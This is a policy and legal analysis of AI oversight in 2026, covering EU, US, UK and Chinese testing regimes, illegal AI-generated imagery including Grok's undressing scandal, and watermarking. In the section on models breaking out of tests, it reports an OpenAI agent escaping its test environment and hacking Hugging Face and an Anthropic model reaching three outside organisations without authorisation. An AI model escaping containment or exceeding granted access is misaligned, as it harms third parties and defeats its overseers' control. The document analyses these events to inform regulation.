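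The AI Office will have more trouble finding staff than legal powers. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, of whom over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. If ten providers each released four models a year, the unit would receive 40 Model Reports, about one for each member of staff, in addition to its work testing models and investigating incidents. AISI needed five months and an outside firm to build one hard cyber range. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Omnibus has also made the AI Office responsible for many systems that companies build on their own models.

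### Thirty days in the United States

Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, is the basis for the NSA's classified benchmark. It gives American officials a way to test models but hardly any power to require testing. A developer whose model might meet the benchmark may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order also provides for trusted partners outside the government. The scheme is voluntary and requires no licence, so even a developer that takes part can release its model whatever the NSA finds.

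Thirty days is roughly 20 business days, the period considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code. That leaves little time for a developer to repair its safeguards and for the NSA to retest them. If the agency found a serious weakness on day 25, it would have to persuade the company to wait.

The agencies drew up a framework for the scheme in August but have not published it. Outsiders therefore do not know what level of ability makes a model "covered", or what the government asks of a company whose model crosses that level.

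CAISI works more openly, under agreements with individual developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are also voluntary. CAISI doesn't need one for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which anyone can download. This makes open-weight models the easiest for officials to access, though they are also the ones officials are least able to stop.

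On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission used consumer-protection law to demand documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent them civil investigative demands, which are compulsory and work much like subpoenas. Axios reported this from a person familiar with the investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Such an investigation can establish what went wrong after an incident, but it is a poor substitute for testing a model before release, because the agency looks for harm to consumers and has no cyber range.

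### Testing by agreement in Britain

AISI has no statutory powers. It tests a company's model with the company's permission, on agreed terms, and cannot fine anyone or delay a release. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later AISI still works by agreement.

AISI has nevertheless produced some of the best public evidence on what models can do. For Zero Energy it had versions of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is close to the access the EU would have to demand by formal decision. AISI's technical reputation partly explains this access. Companies get a careful test of their product from people they do not have to fear, and a favourable result is useful publicity. Publication is also AISI's only real means of pressure, since a company that ignored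 a serious finding would have to explain itself to customers and other governments.

### What to publish

There are good reasons for secrecy. Criminals could use a detailed report on how a model took over a network to choose a model, build the right scaffold and estimate how many attempts they would need. Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the test. Companies may show officials more if they know competitors will not see it.

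The case for publishing is that tests are often wrong. Readers can judge how much to discount the Zero Energy result because AISI disclosed the misconfigured router and the missing defenders. The AI judge's rating of 40% of jailbreak attempts as successful looked convincing until a person read the answers. Nobody outside the government can catch such an error in a classified test, and the people inside may have little reason to look for one, especially if the result suits the agency or the company.

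These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Officials should keep the test tasks, the exploits and the ways past safeguards secret, because revealing them would be dangerous. But a criminal gains almost nothing from learning which models the NSA has tested, how many runs it used, what kind of network it attacked, or whether it asked for changes before release. The unpublished American framework keeps much more secret than the argument for secrecy justifies. The EU is not especially open either, since its AI Office receives full reports while the public gets summaries at most. However, the EU must give reasons when it acts against a company, and a court can review them.

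### Whether companies should have a choice

Defenders of voluntary access can point to AISI. Evaluators need help from the engineers who built a model to measure its full ability, and a company threatened with a fine may supply only what the order lists, with its lawyers reading every question first. A voluntary arrangement can also begin while a model is still in training, whereas a formal evaluation in the EU starts with a consultation of the Board and a written decision. Governments outside the United States have a further reason for caution, because an American company can respond to heavy demands by delaying or withholding its model in their markets.

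Voluntary access lets the company decide who tests its models, when, and under what conditions. The developers officials most need to examine, those with careless safety teams, are also the most likely to refuse. Even willing companies can be slow. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by more than half during a three-month wait like ENISA's, so a defender who plans around the test results is planning for models that others have already surpassed.

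Compulsory powers seem most useful when held in reserve. If a company knows that the AI Office can order access to its model's weights, it has a reason to agree to reasonable terms beforehand. The events of the autumn fit this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, and the Office sent formal requests after judging them insufficient. Without Article 91, it could only have asked again. Britain and the United States have no such powers designed for AI models, and their present success depends on a few large companies continuing to find cooperation worthwhile.

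### Models that broke out of their tests

The AI Office wanted those documents because of two incidents that the companies disclosed in July 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model under test gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as the first test of how far the AI Act reaches. The difficulty is that the Act largely leaves testing alone. The companies' defence could run as follows:

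1. The Act does not apply to the testing of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.
2. Neither company had yet placed these models on the market or put them into service.
3. A model does not enter the market or go into service by escaping from a test.
4. The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not cover these tests.
5. Therefore the Act does not apply to how the companies ran them.

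The first premise holds, since Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text, shows that Article 2(8) still excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before that point. Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company builds and uses purely for scientific research, but this would help the companies much less, because a model that a company means to sell does not have research as its sole purpose.

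The second premise is partly a question of fact. Euronews reports that the incidents occurred before the models were on the EU market. But the European Commission counts all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model. If one of the escaped models was an improved version of a model already on the EU market, the test did not take place "prior to" the model being placed on the market. A model would clearly be new only if it came from a new pre-training run.

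Use inside the company could also defeat the second premise. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research, argues that Article 2(8) exempts only work done before any deployment, internal or external. Once a company puts a system into use for its own staff, the Act would apply unless the sole purpose was scientific research. Testing a model that already writes OpenAI's code would therefore not make it exempt. The argument is weaker for these companies because they are American, and the definition of "putting into service" covers a company's own use "in the Union". The definition also refers only to AI systems, and Apollo Research acknowledges that the position of models used internally is less certain.

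The third premise looks strong. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose. OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to describe an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

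A Commission official who spoke to Euronews anonymously took the opposite view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to want such a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one. The test in Article 2(8) is whether a company has placed the model on the market, and a model can do great damage to companies in the market without anyone having offered it for sale there.

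The fourth premise probably holds, but it is weaker than it first appears. Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could include a test that reaches the live internet. However, the Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in order to gather data. That definition covers a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients, but not a model that was supposed to stay in a simulated network. The exception would fit better if a company had knowingly connected the test to the internet.

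So if both models were new and nobody was yet using them for other work, the defence succeeds on the wording of Article 2(8). The Commission's best reply is that other provisions would make little sense if Article 2(8) removed everything before release from the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", sale or use. Recital 114 refers to measures along the model's entire lifecycle, which, under the Commission's guidelines, begins with the large pre-training run. Providers must also notify the Commission of a powerful model before they have finished training it. According to Lexis+, the Commission accepts in a question-and-answer document that several duties relate to the development stage.

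The companies also have a textual answer to this. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so on that reading Article 55 had nothing to apply to in July. Recital 97 supports both sides. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but also that the definition should not cover models used solely for research and development before release. In any case, recitals cannot override the articles, and the guidelines do not bind providers.

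The two sets of provisions are consistent if the lifecycle duties apply only once a model is released but then also cover its development before release. Suppose Alder trains a model in March, an agent built on it breaks into a supplier's network during a test in May, and Alder releases the model in September. On release, Alder becomes the model's provider and has to show that it assessed and reduced risks throughout the model's development. The May break-in would be strong evidence that it had not. Pistillo makes a similar distinction when he warns against confusing the status of internal deployment with the duties that apply to covered models before their public release.

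This reading gives effect to every provision. But if Alder decides after the break-in that the model is too dangerous to sell, it never becomes the model's provider and may owe nothing under Article 55, unless its internal use counts as placing the model on the market. Awkwardly, the Act would then cover a careless test of a moderately dangerous model but not an equally careless test of a more dangerous one. Scannell is probably right that the drafters "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests.

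Other laws still apply, as Article 2(8) requires. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that the hacking of Hugging Face was illegal under the state's law on computer crime. OpenAI rejects the claim as baseless.

The Commission also faces a timing problem. The duties on systemic risk were already in force in July, but Article 101, which provides for fines, began to apply only on 2 August. A company could object that the Commission may not fine it for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor containment continued into August, or that a company had answered its requests incompletely. The Code may also be relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and Pistillo points out that it commits them to keep developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. That commitment cannot extend the scope of the Act, but the Commission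 must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter said the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That wording suggests the Commission may rely on Article 55 as well as the comparison with a virus. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

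Formal proceedings might not lead to a quick decision. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining similar powers under the Digital Services Act, but imposed no fines in the first year. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the July breaches, the company can take the case to the Court of Justice. Only that court can authoritatively decide how far the testing exemption extends.

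## Illegal content

The law defines in advance which content is illegal, and generating a single picture can be an offence even if other free programs could have produced the same one. Officials therefore don't have to estimate how much a model adds to what people could already do, as they must when deciding whether a model supports cyberattacks.

Cyber evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its ability. Officials testing for illegal content leave the safeguards on, because they mainly need to know what the finished product gives a customer. Two products built on the same model can therefore get opposite verdicts.

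### Illegal, harmful and lawful

Content is illegal if a law forbids making, possessing or sharing it. Much harmful content is legal. For example, a chatbot that encourages a teenager to skip meals may do serious harm, but its advice is rarely a crime in itself.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case of illegal content, because nearly every country bans it and an official can usually recognise it from the file alone. But countries differ on images that involve no real child. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images of children who do not exist. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show minors, so US prosecutors generally rely on obscenity law for wholly synthetic images.

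An image file alone does not show whether the image is an unlawful non-consensual intimate image (NCII). One of two very similar nudes may be lawful and the other unlawful because only one of the women consented. Jurisdictions also define "intimate" differently. The new EU ban requires exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, while British law on sharing intimate images also includes breasts, buttocks and genitals covered only by underwear.

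Whether it is illegal to have or share terrorist instructions often depends on the person's purpose. In Britain, it is an offence to collect or keep, without a reasonable excuse, information useful to a terrorist. US federal law punishes teaching someone to make a bomb only if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a violent crime or knows that the pupil intends to use it that way. Keeping the same instructions could therefore be a crime in Britain but lawful in the United States.

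Defamation depends on whether a statement is false and damages someone's reputation, which the text alone does not show. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. A life drawing, a medical diagram or a picture of a consenting adult may be explicit without being illegal.

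A filter has little information beyond the request and the output. That is often enough to recognise CSAM but not to establish consent, purpose or truth, so a provider that tries to block all other illegal outputs will inevitably block some lawful ones too.

### What the EU banned on 2 December 2026

The ban was not in the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed a similar one at the same time.

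The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains two prohibitions. Article 5(1)(ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as defined in the 2011 directive, regardless of consent.

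A provider breaks either prohibition by marketing a system, or putting one into service, in one of two situations:

- Producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

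The ban therefore applies if there is either a forbidden purpose or a lack of safeguards. An organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if it does so for a forbidden purpose. A design agency that makes lawful advertisements with a poorly protected image generator does not break the ban, nor does one that produces a forbidden image by accident. An agency breaks it by deliberately bypassing a lawful system's safeguards to produce such images.

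According to recital 12, as given in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the prohibition on intimate material does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Brightening an existing nude photograph doesn't count as manipulation, but exposing more of the body does. The prohibition probably doesn't cover sexual stories about a real person, unless text counts as "similar material".

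The phrase "significant technical modification" may cause the most argument. An image model might refuse to produce nudes until its user installs a small add-on file from a public website, which takes a few minutes and no expertise. If that counts as significant, the developer of a downloadable model can disregard the most common way people will misuse it. If it does not, the developer needs safeguards that still work once the add-on is installed, and few may be able to build them. The Commission can still decide which reading applies, because its guidelines on the prohibitions are in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

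The ban applies to systems, so a company does not necessarily break it when its model is used in an unlawful product. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that at least two "nudifier" websites, which undress people in photographs, sent users' pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Each website's operator is probably the provider of its system. Alibaba would be responsible under Article 5 only for its own systems.

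Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. That is more than double the maximum for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court. The AI Office's remit includes systems embedded in very large platforms, while national authorities are mostly responsible for independent nudifiers.

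Those websites are the hardest to control. On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudifiers were still reachable in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seems to be a box that the user ticks to confirm that the person in the photograph has consented. Under Recital 12, a system intended for such material should reliably collect and demonstrate that person's consent, but a tick from the uploader is not evidence of it.

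### Other laws that reach the maker

The Code of Practice mentions child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) only as examples of risks that signatories draw on when they list possible systemic risks (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 1.1, on the Future of Life Institute page). Neither is among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

A signatory could therefore consider such content and, in good faith, leave it out of the full assessment. Under the chapter, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but small open-weight models have made fake nudes for years. The chapter is therefore poorly suited to dealing with this abuse.

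The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal content, which other EU and national laws define. This lets officials act against a nudifier's distribution even if its operator is anonymous or abroad. On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps away from users. Limiting distribution may be more effective than fining an operator who never pays, although Mantzarlis found that nudifier websites also rely on companies such as Cloudflare to operate.

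Criminal law deals with the person who makes or shares the image. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who use AI to make a sexual image of someone without their consent and then make it public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026) describes the directive too broadly, as making it an offence just to produce such an image. Someone who keeps the image on a private computer may commit no crime unless national law goes further.

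Britain goes further than the EU by also prosecuting people who supply the tools. The EU treats a nudifier mainly as an unlawful product, for which a regulator fines a company, while British police can investigate the person who built it. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police on the new offences in the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

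The Online Safety Act, which the British media regulator Ofcom enforces, mainly covers services where people share or search for content. An AI-made image that a user posts counts as user content. But *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a summary by the law firm Katten, explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that gives a user instructions for an attack could therefore fall outside the Act.

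The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries" that a reasonable observer could not tell from real ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with known identical copies, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The Act does not make it a crime to create an image and keep it, or require model developers to prevent one from being made. The Act helps victims who have found an image, whereas the EU ban is meant to stop systems from producing it.

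### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could reply to somebody's photograph and have Grok edit it to undress the person or put them in a sexual pose. The victims included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Nudifier websites usually return the image to the person who requested it, but Grok posted its images on X, where many of the victims had accounts.

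*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of CSAM images from Grok at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which checked a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and scaled up the result, so the true number could be several thousand higher or lower. The group also counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and such a picture of a child is not always CSAM in law. The figure is strong evidence that Grok's safeguards failed on a large scale, but not of how many images were illegal.

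Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom said that the images of undressed people could amount to intimate-image abuse or pornography, and that sexualised images of children could amount to CSAM, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). The European Commission opened its own case against X under the DSA later that month.

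X then announced measures to stop users from editing pictures of people into explicit images. On 15 January Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, and the UK's data-protection regulator later opened another, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. But in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports. Guides to getting past the restrictions were circulating openly. In a stock-market filing, SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

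Neither regulator has reached a decision. On 14 October Ofcom moved its case into a new phase and narrowed it to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom dropped the part about children's access to pornography after X changed its age checks, which Ofcom will keep monitoring. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. The Commission's case was still open in early December.

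In those eleven months the EU proposed, negotiated, adopted and began to apply a ban, largely because of Grok, without finishing the case that prompted it. Vergnolle asks whether new provisions are the best answer when regulators have not yet vigorously enforced the old ones. The DSA required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

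The criticism is largely right about Grok. The DSA already covered X, and a quick decision could have made clear to other platforms that their risk assessment reports must cover integrated chatbots. The AI Omnibus's recitals make the DSA risk assessment the starting point for examining an AI system embedded in a very large platform, and officials would have found nothing about Grok in X's assessment. But the DSA is much less effective against an independent nudifier website, which is a small service compared with X, and the new ban fills that gap.

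The ban would also have covered only some of the images Grok generated. Grok has many uses, so a case against xAI would probably have to rest on missing safeguards. The outcome was reproducible, since many users got it with a short sentence and no technical skill. However, many of the images showed women in bikinis, and the ban on intimate material excludes realistic images that leave the intimate parts covered. Article 5(1)(ba) therefore does not protect the victims of such images, although they may feel just as violated and other laws protect them in many countries.

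### Testing for content nobody may make

A regulator can test a chatbot much as a customer would use it. Ofcom carried out what it calls a behavioural audit of X and Grok in February and March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Its researchers used accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Testing this way shows what the product does with all its filters in place. Ofcom can then compare the results with X's internal records, which the company must supply accurately and on time.

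A careful test of this kind starts from the legal definition of the content. Testers write plain and evasive requests, because some users will try both. They send each request several times, save the outputs and count how many meet the definition. AI judges can make the errors described earlier, so a person should check at least a sample of the outputs. For defamation, the reviewer also needs to know the facts, and for intimate images, whether the person depicted consented.

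Volunteers can solve the problem of consent by donating their own photographs. Without volunteers, testers have to work indirectly. Mantzarlis, for example, gave ten nudifier websites a lifelike AI-generated image of someone who did not exist. None rejected the image for its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

None of the six images was illegal under the ban on intimate material, because they showed no identifiable person. They are still good evidence against the websites, which had no obvious way to detect that the person was invented and so would probably have processed a real stranger's photograph the same way. They are weaker evidence about famous people, whose faces a website might recognise and block. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process photographs or a legal safe harbour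 for testing with donated images.

Safeguards against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are hard to test because no volunteer's consent can make the material lawful. A tester who gets a model to produce an abuse image may have committed a serious crime by making it, and another by keeping it as evidence. A responsible company therefore has a strong reason not to run such tests, but without them it cannot show that its safeguards work.

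In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for such output. Authorised testers could examine a model before its release without risking prosecution, and also check its protections against extreme pornography and NCII. Restricting the permission to named organisations makes it harder for an offender to pose as a researcher. But the permission does not oblige anyone to test, so a careless developer could choose not to apply.

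The EU largely leaves the legality of such red-teaming to its member states. Recital 13 of the Omnibus accepts legitimate red-teaming that checks whether a system complies with the ban, provided that a "without right" defence applies under national law, but a recital cannot create that defence. A laboratory might therefore be able to run a test lawfully in one member state but not in another, even though the product is on sale in both.

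Testers without permission can still check whether the training data contained known abuse images by comparing the data's digital fingerprints with the lists that child-protection organisations keep. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory used such methods to find links to more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. Testers can also disconnect the image generator, send forbidden requests to the input filter, and count how many the filter lets through.

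The second method measures only one safeguard. If the filter misses 2% of requests and the model would refuse 90% of those, only 0.2% of the original requests would produce an image, but a tester who is not allowed to run the model cannot measure that refusal rate. The main argument for authorised testing is that indirect tests can show that a safeguard is weak but not how often the whole system fails.

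### China's question banks

China turns the question of how much illegal output is too much into numbers. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out basic security requirements for generative AI services and builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. A company can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else. These are the main tests of a model's answers in the 2024 document:

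| Type of question | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The company checks the first kind of answer with human review, keyword search and a classification model. The 31 risks include obscenity, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and inciting people to subvert state power. An "acceptable" answer must therefore avoid much more than what a European court would consider a crime.

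The limit on refusing questions that a chatbot should answer, in the last row of the table, is the most useful idea for other countries. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the second test but fail the third. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious company might otherwise have its chatbot refuse. Europe's ban contains no comparable limit on refusing lawful requests.

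A sample of 1,000 is reasonably large for a threshold of 90%. If 900 answers are acceptable, the Wilson interval described earlier runs from 88% to 92%, so a very poor service is unlikely to pass by luck. The smaller samples give less precise estimates, and a service that wrongly refuses 7% of all such questions would still have about a 10% chance of passing the third test.

A 90% threshold would be indefensible for CSAM, because a service could pass after producing 100 abuse images in 1,000 attempts. The Chinese test applies that threshold to an average over 31 risks, which can hide a serious failure in one of them. If 60 of the 1,000 questions concerned a single risk and the service failed all 60, it could still score 94% and pass.

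### What a thousand clean answers prove

Suppose that authorised testers ask a model for forbidden images 1,000 times and get none. It would be natural to report a failure rate of zero, but a model that fails rarely could easily have got through 1,000 attempts without a failure. To find the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with n clean results, statisticians usually look for the rate at which so good a result would have only a 5% chance:

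(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 1,000, p is 0.299%. A model with that failure rate would produce about 3,000 forbidden images in a million attempts. The next table shows the same calculation for larger tests.

| Attempts without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Forbidden outputs per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
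| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. The limits hold only if the test prompts resemble what real users send, which is doubtful for users who share tips on getting past filters. The testers must also recognise every failure. If they miss half of them, the limit for 1,000 clean results rises to 0.6%, or 6,000 outputs per million attempts.

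The same failure rate in testing is much more reassuring for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, because a host can limit repeated attempts. At a failure rate of 0.3%, someone who tries 50 times has a 14% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. Closing the account after three blocked attempts would cut that chance to less than 1%, unless the person opens new accounts. Someone who has downloaded the model can keep trying without limit.

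### How much prevention to require

The EU ban does not require safeguards that never fail, although its wording is inconsistent. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 accepts state-of-the-art measures that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article prevails over the recital, but no test of practical size could prove that a system never fails, so a company could realistically meet only the weaker standard. The word "reproducible" also supports this reading, because a single result that nobody can repeat would not show that a provider broke the ban.

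A fair standard could be strict about what a company can control. The company should test its system with a stated number of attempts, perform about as well as the best comparable systems, and stop a reported method of misuse within days. xAI would have struggled to stop misuse that quickly. According to a Reuters report in The News International, Grok was still generating sexualised images after the January changes, even when users stated that the people shown had not consented. The resources a company gives to safety also matter. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

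The standard should also vary with the content. Almost nobody loses anything of value when a filter wrongly blocks an image that resembles CSAM, apart from police and child-protection workers, who can get special access. A company can reasonably accept thousands of wrongly blocked requests to prevent one CSAM image. Filtering written answers about terrorism as strictly would deny information to historians, journalists and content moderators, and many of the answers it prevented would have been lawful anyway.

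The main free-expression objection to filtering is that even if a legislature bans only a narrow category of content, a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover will block much more. According to Recital 14, the ban is closely tailored because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. But a filter cannot detect consent, so the simplest way to comply is to refuse all nudity. An artist who wants to work from her own body, or a breast-cancer charity that needs a realistic illustration, would then be unable to generate images that the law deliberately left legal.

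The objection is weaker for intimate images than for text. The artist can still photograph or paint herself, and specialised products, which can verify consent or professional status, handle most of the medical uses that recital 12 protects. A woman whose neighbour has made fake nudes of her has no comparable alternative. The objection is stronger for defamation and political speech, because a filter that removes every damaging claim about a politician also removes true claims.

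European regulators could reduce the problem by adopting China's limit on refusals but not its list of forbidden subjects. They could test each large service with a few hundred lawful requests about nudity, sexual health, extremism and public figures, and publish how many it refused. Companies would then have a reason to make their filters more precise, not just stricter.

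## Transparency duties for synthetic media

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, officials only have to establish whether a machine made or altered the content, and whether people can find that out. They do not have to judge whether a model or its output could do harm, as they do under the rules described so far. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) therefore treat even a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on a good year as a deepfake that needs a label.

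Article 50 contains four duties. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and organisations that use emotion-recognition or biometric-categorisation systems must inform the people exposed to them. The other two concern synthetic media. DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes between marking, which embeds a signal that makes the content detectable as artificial, and disclosure, which is a notice that people can see. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark, and Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose.

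### What providers must mark

Suppose an advertising agency uses a commercial video generator to make the lawful deepfake mentioned earlier, of a politician opening a bakery she never visited. The company that provides the generator must mark the file and give people outside the company a way to detect the mark.

The marking duty covers audio, images, video and text, and it applies to providers of AI systems, including open-source ones, but not to providers of models. A developer that publishes only the weights of an image model therefore has no duty to mark anything, although the European Commission encourages it to build marking into the model. The duty falls on whoever turns those weights into an app. For a model with systemic risk, marking may also be one of the ways its provider reduces that risk under Article 55.

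Systems are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. These exceptions cover removing red-eye, correcting grammar, translating a text and colouring a black-and-white film, but not summarising a text, replacing a face, or deleting a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning. A third exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, such as an AI undercover agent.

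The marking and detection methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a reliable method distinguishes the system's output from other content under normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations or a deliberate attack. An interoperable method works across different companies' systems. These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. A company can therefore comply even if a skilled attacker can remove its marks, provided no feasible method works better.

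### How marks work and how to test them

Signed metadata is a short record attached to a file. The generator writes that AI made the content, computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the content or the record. The record is therefore hard to forge, but it is easily lost because a screenshot does not copy it. A watermark is part of the content itself, for example a pattern of tiny changes to many pixels, so it can survive a screenshot.

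A watermark in text has to affect the choice of words, because there are no pixels to alter. In one well-known method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half, called "green". Ordinary writing contains about 50% green words. If 130 of 200 words are green, that is strong evidence of a watermark, because chance would produce so many less than once in 50,000 texts. In a text of 40 words, the same share of green words would arise by chance about once in 25 texts. If somebody replaces half of the 200 words, the expected number of green words falls to 115, which chance alone would equal or exceed about once in 50 texts. A detector strict enough to avoid flagging human writing would miss that text.

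Watermarking text by favouring some words over others has led to complaints about quality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text.

A regulator would want to measure how often the detector recognises marked content, how often it wrongly flags authentic content, and how much the recognition rate falls after marked content is edited. A simple test could use 10,000 of the system's images and 10,000 real photographs. The testers would run the detector on all of them, then compress, crop and re-photograph the marked images and run it again. Finally, they would try to remove the marks.

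Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 10,000 real photographs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.03%, by the calculation used earlier for illegal images. At that rate, a platform that receives 100 million authentic photographs a day would wrongly label 30,000 of them, some perhaps evidence of a crime. The provider can reduce false alarms by making the detector require stronger evidence before it labels an image, but the detector will then miss more edited images.

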